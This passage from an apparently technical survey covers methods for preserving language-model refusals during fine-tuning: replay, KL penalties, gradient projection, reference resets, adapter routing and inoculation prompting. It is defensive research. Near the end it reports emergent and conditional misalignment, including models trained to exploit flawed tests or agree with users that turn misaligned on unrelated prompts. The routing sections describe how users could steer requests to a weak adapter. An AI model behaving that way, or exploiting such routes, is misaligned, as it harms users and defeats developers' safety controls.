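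Until there is better evidence, the buffer probably has to grow or change as the model learns. A developer could write harmful requests for each new subject, or have the model propose them. The refusals should come from people or from a model that reliably refuses such requests, since the current model may already answer them. If the buffer is limited to 500 examples, an even split across ten subjects would leave 50 for each, so the developer would also have to decide how many old examples to remove.

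Someone still has to notice that the model has gained a skill, but the timing matters much less than it does for a snapshot. If the new examples arrive 1,000 steps late, the model may answer harmful chemistry questions in the meantime. The refusals in the buffer are still the same as they would have been earlier, and training on them can begin to correct this.

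## Fixed references and limits on each update

Replay preserves old behavior by training on examples of it. Other methods restrict how training can change the model. Some penalize the model for differing from a *reference model*, a frozen earlier version of itself. Others alter each update or choose which examples contribute to it. All of them can apply the same procedure to every batch, provided that nobody replaces the reference model during training.

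### A penalty for leaving the aligned model

The usual penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen aligned model, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

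Suppose the reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and we count only whether the model refuses. The divergence is only 0.004 if the current model refuses 98% of the time, but it rises to 0.14 at 90% and 1.61 at 50%, so a penalty on it mainly discourages large changes.

But the penalty protects refusal directly only if the program computes it on harmful requests. In ordinary fine-tuning, the inputs $x$ are math or coding problems, which neither model refuses. The penalty then protects refusal only indirectly, by limiting how much the network changes overall.

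In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when two 3-billion-parameter models train on math or code. They compared 112 measurements of refusal, truthfulness, bias and other traits before and after training. Plain fine-tuning moved them by 4.68 percentage points on average, compared with 4.26 points with the penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ and 2.29 at $\beta = 0.5$.

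Bach and colleagues found that a KL penalty toward the aligned model hardly helped. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each of four tasks, and the penalty lowered the average only from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 43.6% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose slightly. The penalty may have been too weak, since the smallest $\beta$ that Elcock and colleagues tried also did little.

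Reinforcement learning often includes the same penalty. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. If $g(r)$ is the chance that a way of answering $r$ succeeds, the best policy under the penalty is

$$p^*(r\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the probability of successful answers and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference, the share of safe answers doesn't change. Independence is plausible for math problems, but not for a harmful coding request if the checker rewards any program that runs. If the reference complies with such a request 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, compliance rises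 to 6.9% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the change in safety, but it can be very loose. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, it permits a change of 60 points, while the actual change is 6. In their experiments, models trained with verifiable rewards in math or coding stayed as safe as before or became safer on five sets of harmful prompts. Elcock and colleagues found an average change of only 1.53 points after such training, compared with 4.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty probably isn't the only reason for the smaller change, because supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty still changed the models more than reinforcement learning did.

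Learning without Forgetting (LwF) can also use one fixed reference. In the version that Alssum and colleagues adapted for safety, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}}}\left[\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2\right],$$

where $h$ is the last hidden state and $h_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the aligned model. With this one teacher throughout, there is nothing to do at later switches, but by the twentieth task the teacher would be a model that had learned none of the previous nineteen. Alssum and colleagues trained on only one later task, so their results don't show how much that would cost.

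Both penalties require the reference model's outputs on each batch. If training changes only a LoRA adapter, the program can compute these outputs without storing a second model by skipping the adapter's term $BAx$ and using only the frozen original weights.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection compares two gradients at every step. One, $g_{\text{user}}$, comes from the current data and the other, $g_{\text{safe}}$, from stored safety examples. If $g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, a step that lowers the task loss would raise the safety loss. A-GEM then replaces the task gradient with

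$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}},$$

which is perpendicular to the safety gradient.

Take $g_{\text{user}} = (2, -2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 2)$. Their product is $2 - 4 = -2$, so they conflict. The squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 5, and the projected gradient is

$$(2, -2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(1, 2) = (2.4, -1.2).$$

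With a step size of 0.1, the original update would lower the task loss by about 0.8 and raise the safety loss by about 0.2. The projected update would lower the task loss by 0.72 and, to a first approximation, leave the safety loss unchanged.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, made two changes. Their method adds the safety gradient to the projected one,

$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\,g_{\text{safe}},$$

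so training also pushes toward safety. With $\rho = 1$, the example gives $(3.4, 0.8)$, which lowers the task loss by 0.52 and the safety loss by 0.5. They also compute $g_{\text{safe}}$ differently. Instead of training on written refusals, SafeGrad minimizes the KL divergence from a frozen aligned model on the safety examples. The reference distribution contains much more information than one refusal. With only ten safety examples, 4.6% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 31.5% when the method used written refusals.

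The main tests fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly movie-review sentences, with harmful examples mixed in. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% with SafeGrad. Simply mixing 100 safety examples into the data gave a slightly lower rate of 3.1% at a 5% harmful share, but the rate reached 37.5% at 25%. Accuracy on the reviews averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with plain fine-tuning.

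The small loss in accuracy makes sense because the projection removes little of the gradient. With entirely harmful data, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.16, and projection at that angle removes about 2.6% of the gradient's squared length.

With entirely harmless data, the cosine was 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. Harmless data can still weaken refusal, perhaps partly because projection prevents harm only to first order. Suppose the safety loss is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,\theta^2$ and the model starts at the safe value, 0. The safety gradient there is zero, so no update conflicts with it, but a step of 0.1 raises the safety loss to 0.5. The gradient points back toward safety only at the next step. SafeGrad also starts with a zero safety gradient, because the trained model and its reference are identical at first. On harmless data, its protection probably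 comes mostly from the added safety gradient.

SafeGrad also uses a lot of computation. In one comparison, it used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, nearly four times as much as plain fine-tuning. A version that trains on written refusals and needs no reference model used 14.4 gigabyte-hours, but gave unsafe answers 11.7% of the time, compared with 4.4% for standard SafeGrad.

### Are there separate safety directions?

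A-GEM and SafeGrad recompute the safety gradient at every step. SafeAnchor and similar methods instead protect a small set of stored directions. This takes less computation if the directions stay the same, and it reduces performance only slightly if other tasks don't depend on them.

Evidence that safety depends on few directions doesn't establish the second condition, that those directions are separable from the ones a new task needs. In SafeAnchor, about eight directions per layer were enough to cover most of the Fisher information on the safety examples, but those eight could also be important for math. If a task gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with a safety direction, removing that direction reduces the task progress from a small step by 36%.

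Ponkshe and colleagues tested separability on five Llama and Qwen models. They also reversed the removal experiment, keeping only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along the main directions of alignment training. If these directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have made harmful training more effective but not math training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping them helped with both. When they kept half the directions, choosing the main ones gave 55% accuracy after math training and a harmfulness score of 1.92 after harmful training, while choosing at random gave 53% and 1.78.

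The result for Llama-2-7B is less even. Harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. The half of the directions most important in alignment training retained about 52% of that increase, compared with 21% for a random half. For math, the figures were about 60% and 50%. So in this model the main alignment directions seem more related to harmfulness than to math, though they clearly matter for both.

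Another comparison measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. The changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from math training, even though alignment training pushes the same behavior the opposite way. The internal states for two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with those for math prompts.

This seems to conflict with the finding that removing one refusal direction from a model's internal states can eliminate most of its refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that both can be true. A particular model can have a direction that strongly controls refusal, but that direction may also affect other behavior and may change with further training. Elcock and colleagues provide some evidence that individual models have such a direction. Across their trained models, the distance between internal states for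 harmful and harmless requests had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in refusal. This makes the direction useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that freezing the direction would preserve refusal. In the replay experiments, Llama learned to refuse by another route, which suggests that a model may not need the original direction.

The dispute matters less for SafeGrad. It requires the two gradients to be nearly perpendicular at each step, which a program can check, and it doesn't depend on which directions will matter for safety 1,000 steps later. A method that computes its directions once makes the much stronger assumption that they will still matter for safety later in training. SafeAnchor's results suggest that a fixed set might still work over a limited amount of training, but there is little reason to expect it to cover safety in general.

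### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Bach and colleagues suspected that harmless training examples whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written do much more damage than others. Such examples produce large gradients. Their work does not address the question of directions.

To test this, they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, chosen in three different ways. Every selection was the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the results.

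| Examples chosen | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, such as classification problems. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so learning to reply with one word requires a large change. This fits the idea that damage to refusal can be a side effect of learning a new format.

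The training method selects examples the same way in every batch. It first drops those with unusually high or low loss, which leaves about 68% of the batch. It then computes the size of each remaining example's gradient and trains on the examples closest to the median, keeping 20% of the original batch. The researchers ran it on four tasks in a row: general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. The next table gives the ASR averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

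| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random 20% of each batch | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| 20% closest to the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Average task performance was about the same as with plain fine-tuning for LLaMA and higher for the Qwen models. Choosing the smallest gradients instead lowered the ASR further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Capping gradient size alone barely helped Qwen2.5, whose ASR was still 31.2%. So the choice of examples the model learns from seems to matter, as well as the size of each step.

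Filtering needs no safety data, reference model or task boundaries, although it added 51% to the computation. But it selects examples without measuring safety. It always keeps a fifth of the batch, even if every example damages safety, and it can't correct a model that has already drifted. The ASR with filtering was 18.3%, still far above LLaMA's original 3.2%.

| Method | Needs a reference model | Needs safety data at every step |
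|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the current data | Yes | No |
| LwF with one aligned teacher | Yes | No |
| A-GEM | No | Yes |
| SafeGrad | Yes | Yes |
| SafeGrad with written refusals | No | Yes |
| Filtering by gradient size | No | No |

### Fixed and renewed references

A reference model limits drift only from the moment at which somebody saved it. *Total variation distance* makes the consequence easy to calculate. For two distributions over answers it is

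$$d(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of answers. If the distance is 0.02, the chance of an unsafe answer can differ by at most two percentage points.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the first and last of a series of models is at most the sum of the distances between neighbors:

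$$d(\pi_0, \pi_n) \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} d(\pi_{k-1}, \pi_k).$$

Suppose training runs for 20 stages, and after each stage the model must be within a distance of 0.02 from the reference on a certain harmful request. If the reference is always the original model, the final distance from the original is at most 0.02. If the reference is replaced with the current model after each stage, that distance can reach $20 \times 0.02 = 0.40$. A model that complied 1% of the time at the start could then comply 41% of the time despite passing the test at every stage, compared with at most 3% under a fixed reference.

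The 0.40 is an upper limit. Random changes would partly cancel, but changes that a reward favors don't. In the earlier example, with a reward for complying and $\beta = 0.5$, compliance rose from 1% to 6.9%. With a fixed reference, compliance stays at 6.9% however long training continues. If the program renews the reference and trains to the optimum again, compliance rises to 35.5%, and after a third round to 80.3%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty.

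Renewing the reference also brings back the boundaries that these methods seemed to avoid, because somebody has to decide when to save a new one. SafeAnchor saves a new reference after each domain. A program could save one every 1,000 steps without knowing about tasks, but each renewal would still make the model's behavior at that step the new standard.

Still, a fixed limit on all inputs would keep the model from learning much. With a total variation of at most 0.02, the chance of solving any math problem could rise by only two percentage points over the entire run. The limit makes sense for harmful requests, where the behavior should stay the same, but not for problems the model is supposed to learn.

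### Long reinforcement-learning runs

Some long training runs renew their reference so that the model can keep learning. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually keeps the initial fine-tuned model as its reference, while the classical form of PPO, a common training algorithm, uses the previous version of the policy. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the model learns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this can stall training with verifiable rewards after a few hundred steps. Its later version covers ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model.

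Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe this kind of training at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. When scores on validation problems fell or stopped improving, the team sometimes reset the reference to a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's stored values. Coding scores fell sharply at the end of the first run, then recovered after a reset. The final model gained 14.7 points on math and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

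Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a deeper reason for resets. They construct a problem on which the starting model already finds the best answer at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training first shifts probability to answers that are good but not best. The reward rises, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the final improvement is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare early in training. With repeated resets, the penalty can be strong in each round and the model can still move far from its starting point over many rounds. They prove that this works efficiently for a simplified class of models.

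The theorem covers only answers that earn the highest reward, so it does not protect refusal unless the reward includes it. The same freedom to change the model a lot through small rounds of updates produced the 80.3% above.

Practitioners disagree about resets. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rises while the model drifts away from its reference and does worse on a separate test, typically within 100 to 300 steps. The paper accepts frequent resets only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. If the reference is supposed to preserve the base model's abilities, the paper recommends keeping the reference fixed and using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier. It also advises a $\beta$ of at least 0.001, ten times the value in the NVIDIA run. Even a fixed reference might not have preserved much with a penalty that weak.

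No published experiment seems to have measured refusal before and after each reset in a long run of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested math, coding, puzzles, science and instruction following, but not safety. Cho and colleagues' reassuring results came from training with a fixed reference and early stopping, so they don't show what happens to refusal when the reference is repeatedly reset. Testing this would take fairly little extra work, because every reset already produces a saved model. The test should compare each saved model's refusals with those of the original model, and not only with those at the previous reset, for the reason the 0.40 example illustrates.

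A run could also use two references, a renewed one for the math and coding problems and the original aligned model for a fixed set of harmful requests. The argument for resets doesn't depend on using the same reference for both, but this combination seems untested in long runs.

### Old faults and new skills

A fixed reference preserves whatever was wrong with the old model, which is the usual argument for renewing the reference. Mistral's results with stored outputs showed this effect, and Elcock and colleagues observed it with the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning had improved about as many of the measured behaviors as it had worsened, and a stronger penalty reduced both the improvements and the declines.

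If the reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning, the penalty works against any safety gains from the preference training that follows, because the reference predates them. Olmo 3 was safest after supervised fine-tuning, so that reference would be a good choice for it.

A fixed reference is harder to use when the model learns new skills. A reference that never learned chemistry may answer a dangerous chemistry question with a confident but useless recipe. A safety test may not count this harmless answer as a failure, but the penalty now favors trying to answer over refusing, and the trained model may know enough to answer correctly. Similarly, a reference trained only to chat may give almost arbitrary probabilities to tool calls. SafeGrad has the same limitation because its safety gradient comes from the reference's outputs. A-GEM does not train toward a reference, so it can use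 newly written refusals, but somebody has to write them.

A developer will sometimes have good reason to replace the reference, for example after additional safety training on chemistry. This differs from resetting it after math scores plateau. The developer can first test the new model on both old and new harmful requests, and keep the old reference if the new model does worse on either. The decision then depends on a safety result, not on whether a task has ended.

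## Choosing parameters by task at test time

A fixed reference protects old behavior by limiting how far the shared weights can move, which also limits what the model can learn. Methods that give each task its own parameters leave those for earlier tasks unchanged, but a program has to choose which parameters to use at test time.

The separate parameters can be masks, as in PackNet and Hard Attention to the Task (HAT), or LoRA adapters. They can also be output *heads*, each a final layer for one task on top of a shared network. Another option is a *learned prompt*, a short series of trained vectors that the program feeds into a frozen model along with the input. If an input arrives labeled "task 3", the program loads head, mask, adapter or prompt number 3.

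Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy falls when the task label is missing. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks. With the task label, HAT classified 84.0% of the test images correctly. Without it, the program took the highest score across all ten heads, and accuracy fell to 41.1%. SupSup, another masking method, fell from 87.9% to 44.6%. Each method used the same trained weights with and without the label, so none of the drop was due to forgetting.

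### The right task and the right answer within it

Kim and colleagues split the problem into two factors. For an input $x$, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is

$$P(k, j \mid x) = P(k \mid x)\,P(j \mid x, k),$$

the probability of the task times the probability of the class within that task. If a network gives the right task 50% and the right class within it 90%, the right answer gets 45%. Perfecting the second factor would raise this only to 50%. If accuracies multiplied in the same way, HAT's two results would imply that it found the right task for about 49% of the images.

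Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss is the loss from choosing the task plus the loss from choosing the class. If the first is at most $\delta$ and the second is at most $\epsilon$, the total is at most $\epsilon + \delta$. Conversely, if the total is at most $\eta$, each part is at most $\eta$. This applies even to a network with one head and no explicit router, because its output probabilities imply a choice of task.

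A program can choose the task by asking each task's model how familiar the input looks. Recognizing inputs unlike the training data is called *out-of-distribution detection*. If $d_k(x)$ is the probability, according to detector $k$, that $x$ belongs to task $k$, the program can use

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{d_k(x)}{\sum_i d_i(x)}.$$

If three tasks' detectors return 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for an input, the first task gets a probability of 80%. If they return 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, it gets 40%, although its own detector's score hasn't changed. Each model therefore has to reject other tasks' inputs as well as accept its own. Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors give good task prediction, and vice versa.

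Combining HAT with CSI, a training method that uses rotated images as examples of unfamiliar data, raised accuracy without the task label from 41.1% to 63.3%. Accuracy with the label also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, so better detection of unfamiliar data doesn't account for the whole gain.

Later methods refine the detectors. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds an "unknown" class to every head and picks the head that assigns that class the lowest probability. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary detectors don't use all the information available to a continual learner, which can also compare an input with its other tasks and any stored examples.

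The theory assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is true of digits, since a 2 is never a 7, but a harmful coding request belongs to both coding and safety. One way to remove the overlap is to assign every harmful request to a safety task, so the router has to separate harmful coding requests from harmless ones. The other is to assign harmful coding requests to coding, so the coding branch has to learn to refuse them.

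### A separate branch for refusals

Take the first option, and let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that the router sends to the safety branch. If that branch has an attack success rate (ASR) of $a_s$ and the others $a_o$, the whole system has

$$\text{ASR} = r\,a_s + (1-r)\,a_o.$$

With $a_s = 1\%$ and $a_o = 60\%$, a router that recognizes 95% of harmful requests gives an ASR of about 4%. A router that recognizes half of them gives 30.5%, and a safety branch with $a_s = 0$ would lower that only to 30%.

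Familiarity is a poor basis for this router's choice of parameters. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes inputs unfamiliar to one task from inputs unfamiliar to the whole system. A request for malware may not be unfamiliar in either sense, since it looks like code and the system has trained on plenty of code.

The router could use a harmfulness classifier instead. The classifiers that Cao and colleagues fitted to models' internal states were nearly perfect on requests from the same sources as their training data. The classifier at the last token of the request flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from new sources, even in the original aligned models. The classifier just before the answer flagged 97–99% of these, but it also flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. In fine-tuned models with weakened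 refusal, this classifier missed a median of 39% of harmful requests even when they came from familiar sources. More varied training data might well produce a better router, but these results suggest that it would need retesting after each round of fine-tuning.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a system that depends even more on its router. Each of its LoRA adapters is trained on unsafe data from one domain and then frozen. A router then learns to combine the adapters, token by token and layer by layer, so that the result is safe and informative. Any safety this training adds comes from the router's choices, so a wrong choice can produce the behavior the adapters learned from unsafe data.

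### When every branch has to be safe

The second option needs no separate recognition of harm, but it makes the weakest branch important. Suppose a system has ten adapters, nine with an ASR of 2% and one with 40%. If harmful requests reach them equally often, the average is

$$\frac{9\times 2\% + 40\%}{10} = 5.8\%.$$

If only one harmful request in 100 reaches the weak adapter, the average falls to about 2.4%. But a user who can steer the choice faces an ASR of 40%, whichever average the developer reports. If the user can send the same request to all ten adapters and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one complies is

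$$1 - 0.98^9 \times 0.6 \approx 50\%.$$

Users can steer a router without breaking into the system, because routers choose adapters by the content of the request. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) represents each adapter by the direction of its output on an average example, then picks the adapters whose output on the current query is closest to that direction. Wording a request in terms of an adapter's subject would probably make that adapter more likely to be chosen. New adapters can join the pool without retraining the router, so a single untested adapter can determine the system's worst-case behavior.

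*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) compares routers by their need for training data, extra training and computation. A router can do well on all three and still select an unsafe adapter, because it matches a chemistry question to the adapter that is best at chemistry, regardless of safety.

Testing each adapter separately may not be enough, because two adapters can each weaken refusal slightly and together remove it. SafeAnchor runs one safety test per domain, but ten adapters form 45 pairs, and a router that chooses a pair independently in each of 32 layers can produce about $10^{53}$ combinations. A developer would have to test the combinations that users can reach, or limit how many they can reach.

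### A shared part and a separate part

Some methods divide parameters into a set shared by all tasks and a separate set for each task. DualPrompt, a 2022 method for image classifiers, has one general prompt and one learned prompt per task. At test time, a frozen network turns the image into a vector, and the program picks the task prompt whose stored key is most similar to that vector. The general prompt seems like a good place to store safety behavior, because every input uses it regardless of which task prompt is picked.

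Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, found that DualPrompt picked the right task prompt less than half the time. They also tested a task-free version with a pool of ten prompts. Choosing prompts by similarity gave a final accuracy of 82.1%, choosing at random gave 81.9%, and replacing the pool with a single prompt gave 82.4%. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so the choice hardly mattered. Their full method, with one prompt and a redesigned classifier, reached 87.5%, but most of that gain came from the classifier.

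A single prompt is safer in that a user can't steer the system to a weaker one. But every later task trains the same prompt, so forgetting returns and the system again needs replay or one of the other protections. Park and colleagues tested image classification, so it's unclear whether prompt selection matters as little in a language model.

The alternative is to freeze the shared part after safety training. With one shared adapter and one for task $t$, a layer computes

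$$h = W_0x + B_sA_sx + B_tA_tx.$$

Freezing $B_s$ and $A_s$ preserves the second term for a given $x$, but the model's behavior depends on the sum. If the shared adapter raises the score for refusing by 3 relative to complying, and the task adapter lowers it by 4, the model complies. Task adapters in earlier layers also change the $x$ that reaches this layer, so the frozen term's value can change too.

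Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning tests this design because it freezes the aligned model's weights. Cao and colleagues mostly used LoRA when they fine-tuned models on harmless data. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. With an adapter trained on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions, it complied with 34–59%, even though its original weights were unchanged. With adapters for math and medical questions, it complied with only 0.3–1.4%. Full fine-tuning on the instruction data raised the rate to 53.5–84.4%, so freezing the weights may help somewhat, though the learning rates also differed.

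Results for the same kind of data can conflict. *RefusalGuard* reports that a LoRA adapter trained on math problems substantially weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no change. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. Training settings probably explain some of the disagreement. Chance may also contribute, since runs by Cao and colleagues that used different random seeds but were otherwise identical differed by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't infer an adapter's effect on refusal from the subject of its training data.

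Mixture-of-experts models have a similar division. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some designs add *shared experts* that process every token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained refusal into adapters on the shared experts alone, at most 0.25% of the parameters. The ASR on direct harmful requests fell from 61.3% to 8.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 5.8% to 1.1% for Qwen3.5, with little loss of general ability.

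The protection was much weaker against later training. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the four protected models had ASRs between 33.8% and 87.5%, compared with 53.2% to 94.1% for the unprotected ones. This fine-tuning could also change the shared experts, so these results don't show what freezing them would achieve. But the experts' outputs are added together, as adapter outputs are, so the other parts can still outweigh one that is always active.

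One remedy is to restrict the adapter, as SaLoRA does by keeping its updates away from directions associated with safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that SaLoRA raised the small Llama model's refusal rate to 99% when the fine-tuning data were harmless. When 5% of the data were harmful, it lowered the attack success rate only to 84–88%, from 94–96% with ordinary LoRA.

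*Palette* (2026) trains each adapter to reproduce the original model's internal states outside its own domain, so that the adapter has almost no effect there. The purpose is to relax refusals for authorized users in one domain without affecting the others. The same training could keep a chemistry adapter from weakening refusals about burglary. It does much less to preserve refusals of harmful chemistry requests, because the adapter has to change how the model handles chemistry.

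### Adapters from elsewhere, and merging

People often download adapters that somebody else trained. *You Snooze, You Lose* tested such cases on base models with no refusal training, so safety depended on the adapter alone. Across seven models, it reports an average ASR of 69.8% with adapters trained only on domain data and 1.4% with adapters also trained on safety data. A second network, trained to convert domain-only adapters into safety-trained ones, lowered the ASR to about 13% and kept about 88% of the domain knowledge. Adding an adapter to an aligned model is a safer starting point, but the Llama results above show that it doesn't guarantee a safe result.

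Merging adapters into one set of weights removes the router, so users can no longer influence which adapter handles a request. Every request gets the same mixture, including the effects of the weakest adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four sound adapters into Llama-3.1-8B one after another, and accuracy on math problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. The experiment measured skills rather than safety, but it shows that sound adapters can interfere with one another.

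Merging models can also weaken safety. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-trained models with their base versions, scores on a test of toxic text fell toward the base models' level. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, merging protected safety less well than replay with stored outputs.

Developers can also add safety through an adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained refusal as a separate LoRA patch and added new patches in three rounds, each for another group of jailbreaks. Safety improved steadily and general ability stayed stable, while full training on safety data alone badly damaged one model's general knowledge. The patches were added last, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still work if a coding adapter were added afterward. No published test seems to have measured refusal in an aligned model while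 a router chose from a growing pool of adapters.

### Text as a task label

A task label can also be ordinary text. If a certain instruction appears in all the training examples for one task and in no others, a model can learn to behave differently when the instruction is present, using a single set of weights.

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues proposed "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which fine-tunes a model without a safety prompt and restores the prompt at test time. They hoped the model would associate its new behavior with the prompts used in training, and that the safety prompt would bring back the older behavior.

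With *inoculation prompting*, the developer instead puts the cue in training, by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and leaves it out at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was left out at test time, but often still in capitals.

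Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This fits the loss from the introduction, whose gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The instruction might raise the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, which would reduce the gradient from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model learns them.

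The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code or on exploiting flawed tests gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions when every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction has to describe the behavior, since a similar one that didn't mention errors in the code had no such effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared inoculation prompts with safety instructions added only at test time. They fine-tuned models on data with a built-in fault, such as code that passes only the visible test or answers that always agree with the user. In the coding test, every inoculation prompt worked better than the test-time safety instruction. In the agreement test, the best of seven test-time safety instructions made only a minor difference. These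 tests covered faults learned from the data, so they don't establish how well a restored safety prompt protects refusal.

In an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct, changing only the first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made inoculation much less effective. A useful rule was to choose instructions that produced the unwanted behavior before training. In four of the five cases tested, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked for inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

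### When the cue fails to separate the behaviors

A text cue has no exact boundary, and a model may treat a related prompt as if it were the cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) show that a model can also learn a cue that nobody intended. They trained models on insecure code in several ways, then asked them unrelated questions with and without features of the training prompts, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

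| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing good chat data into training made the models behave well in chat but did not remove what they had learned in the coding format. Training on good data afterward removed much more of it, though a trace remained.

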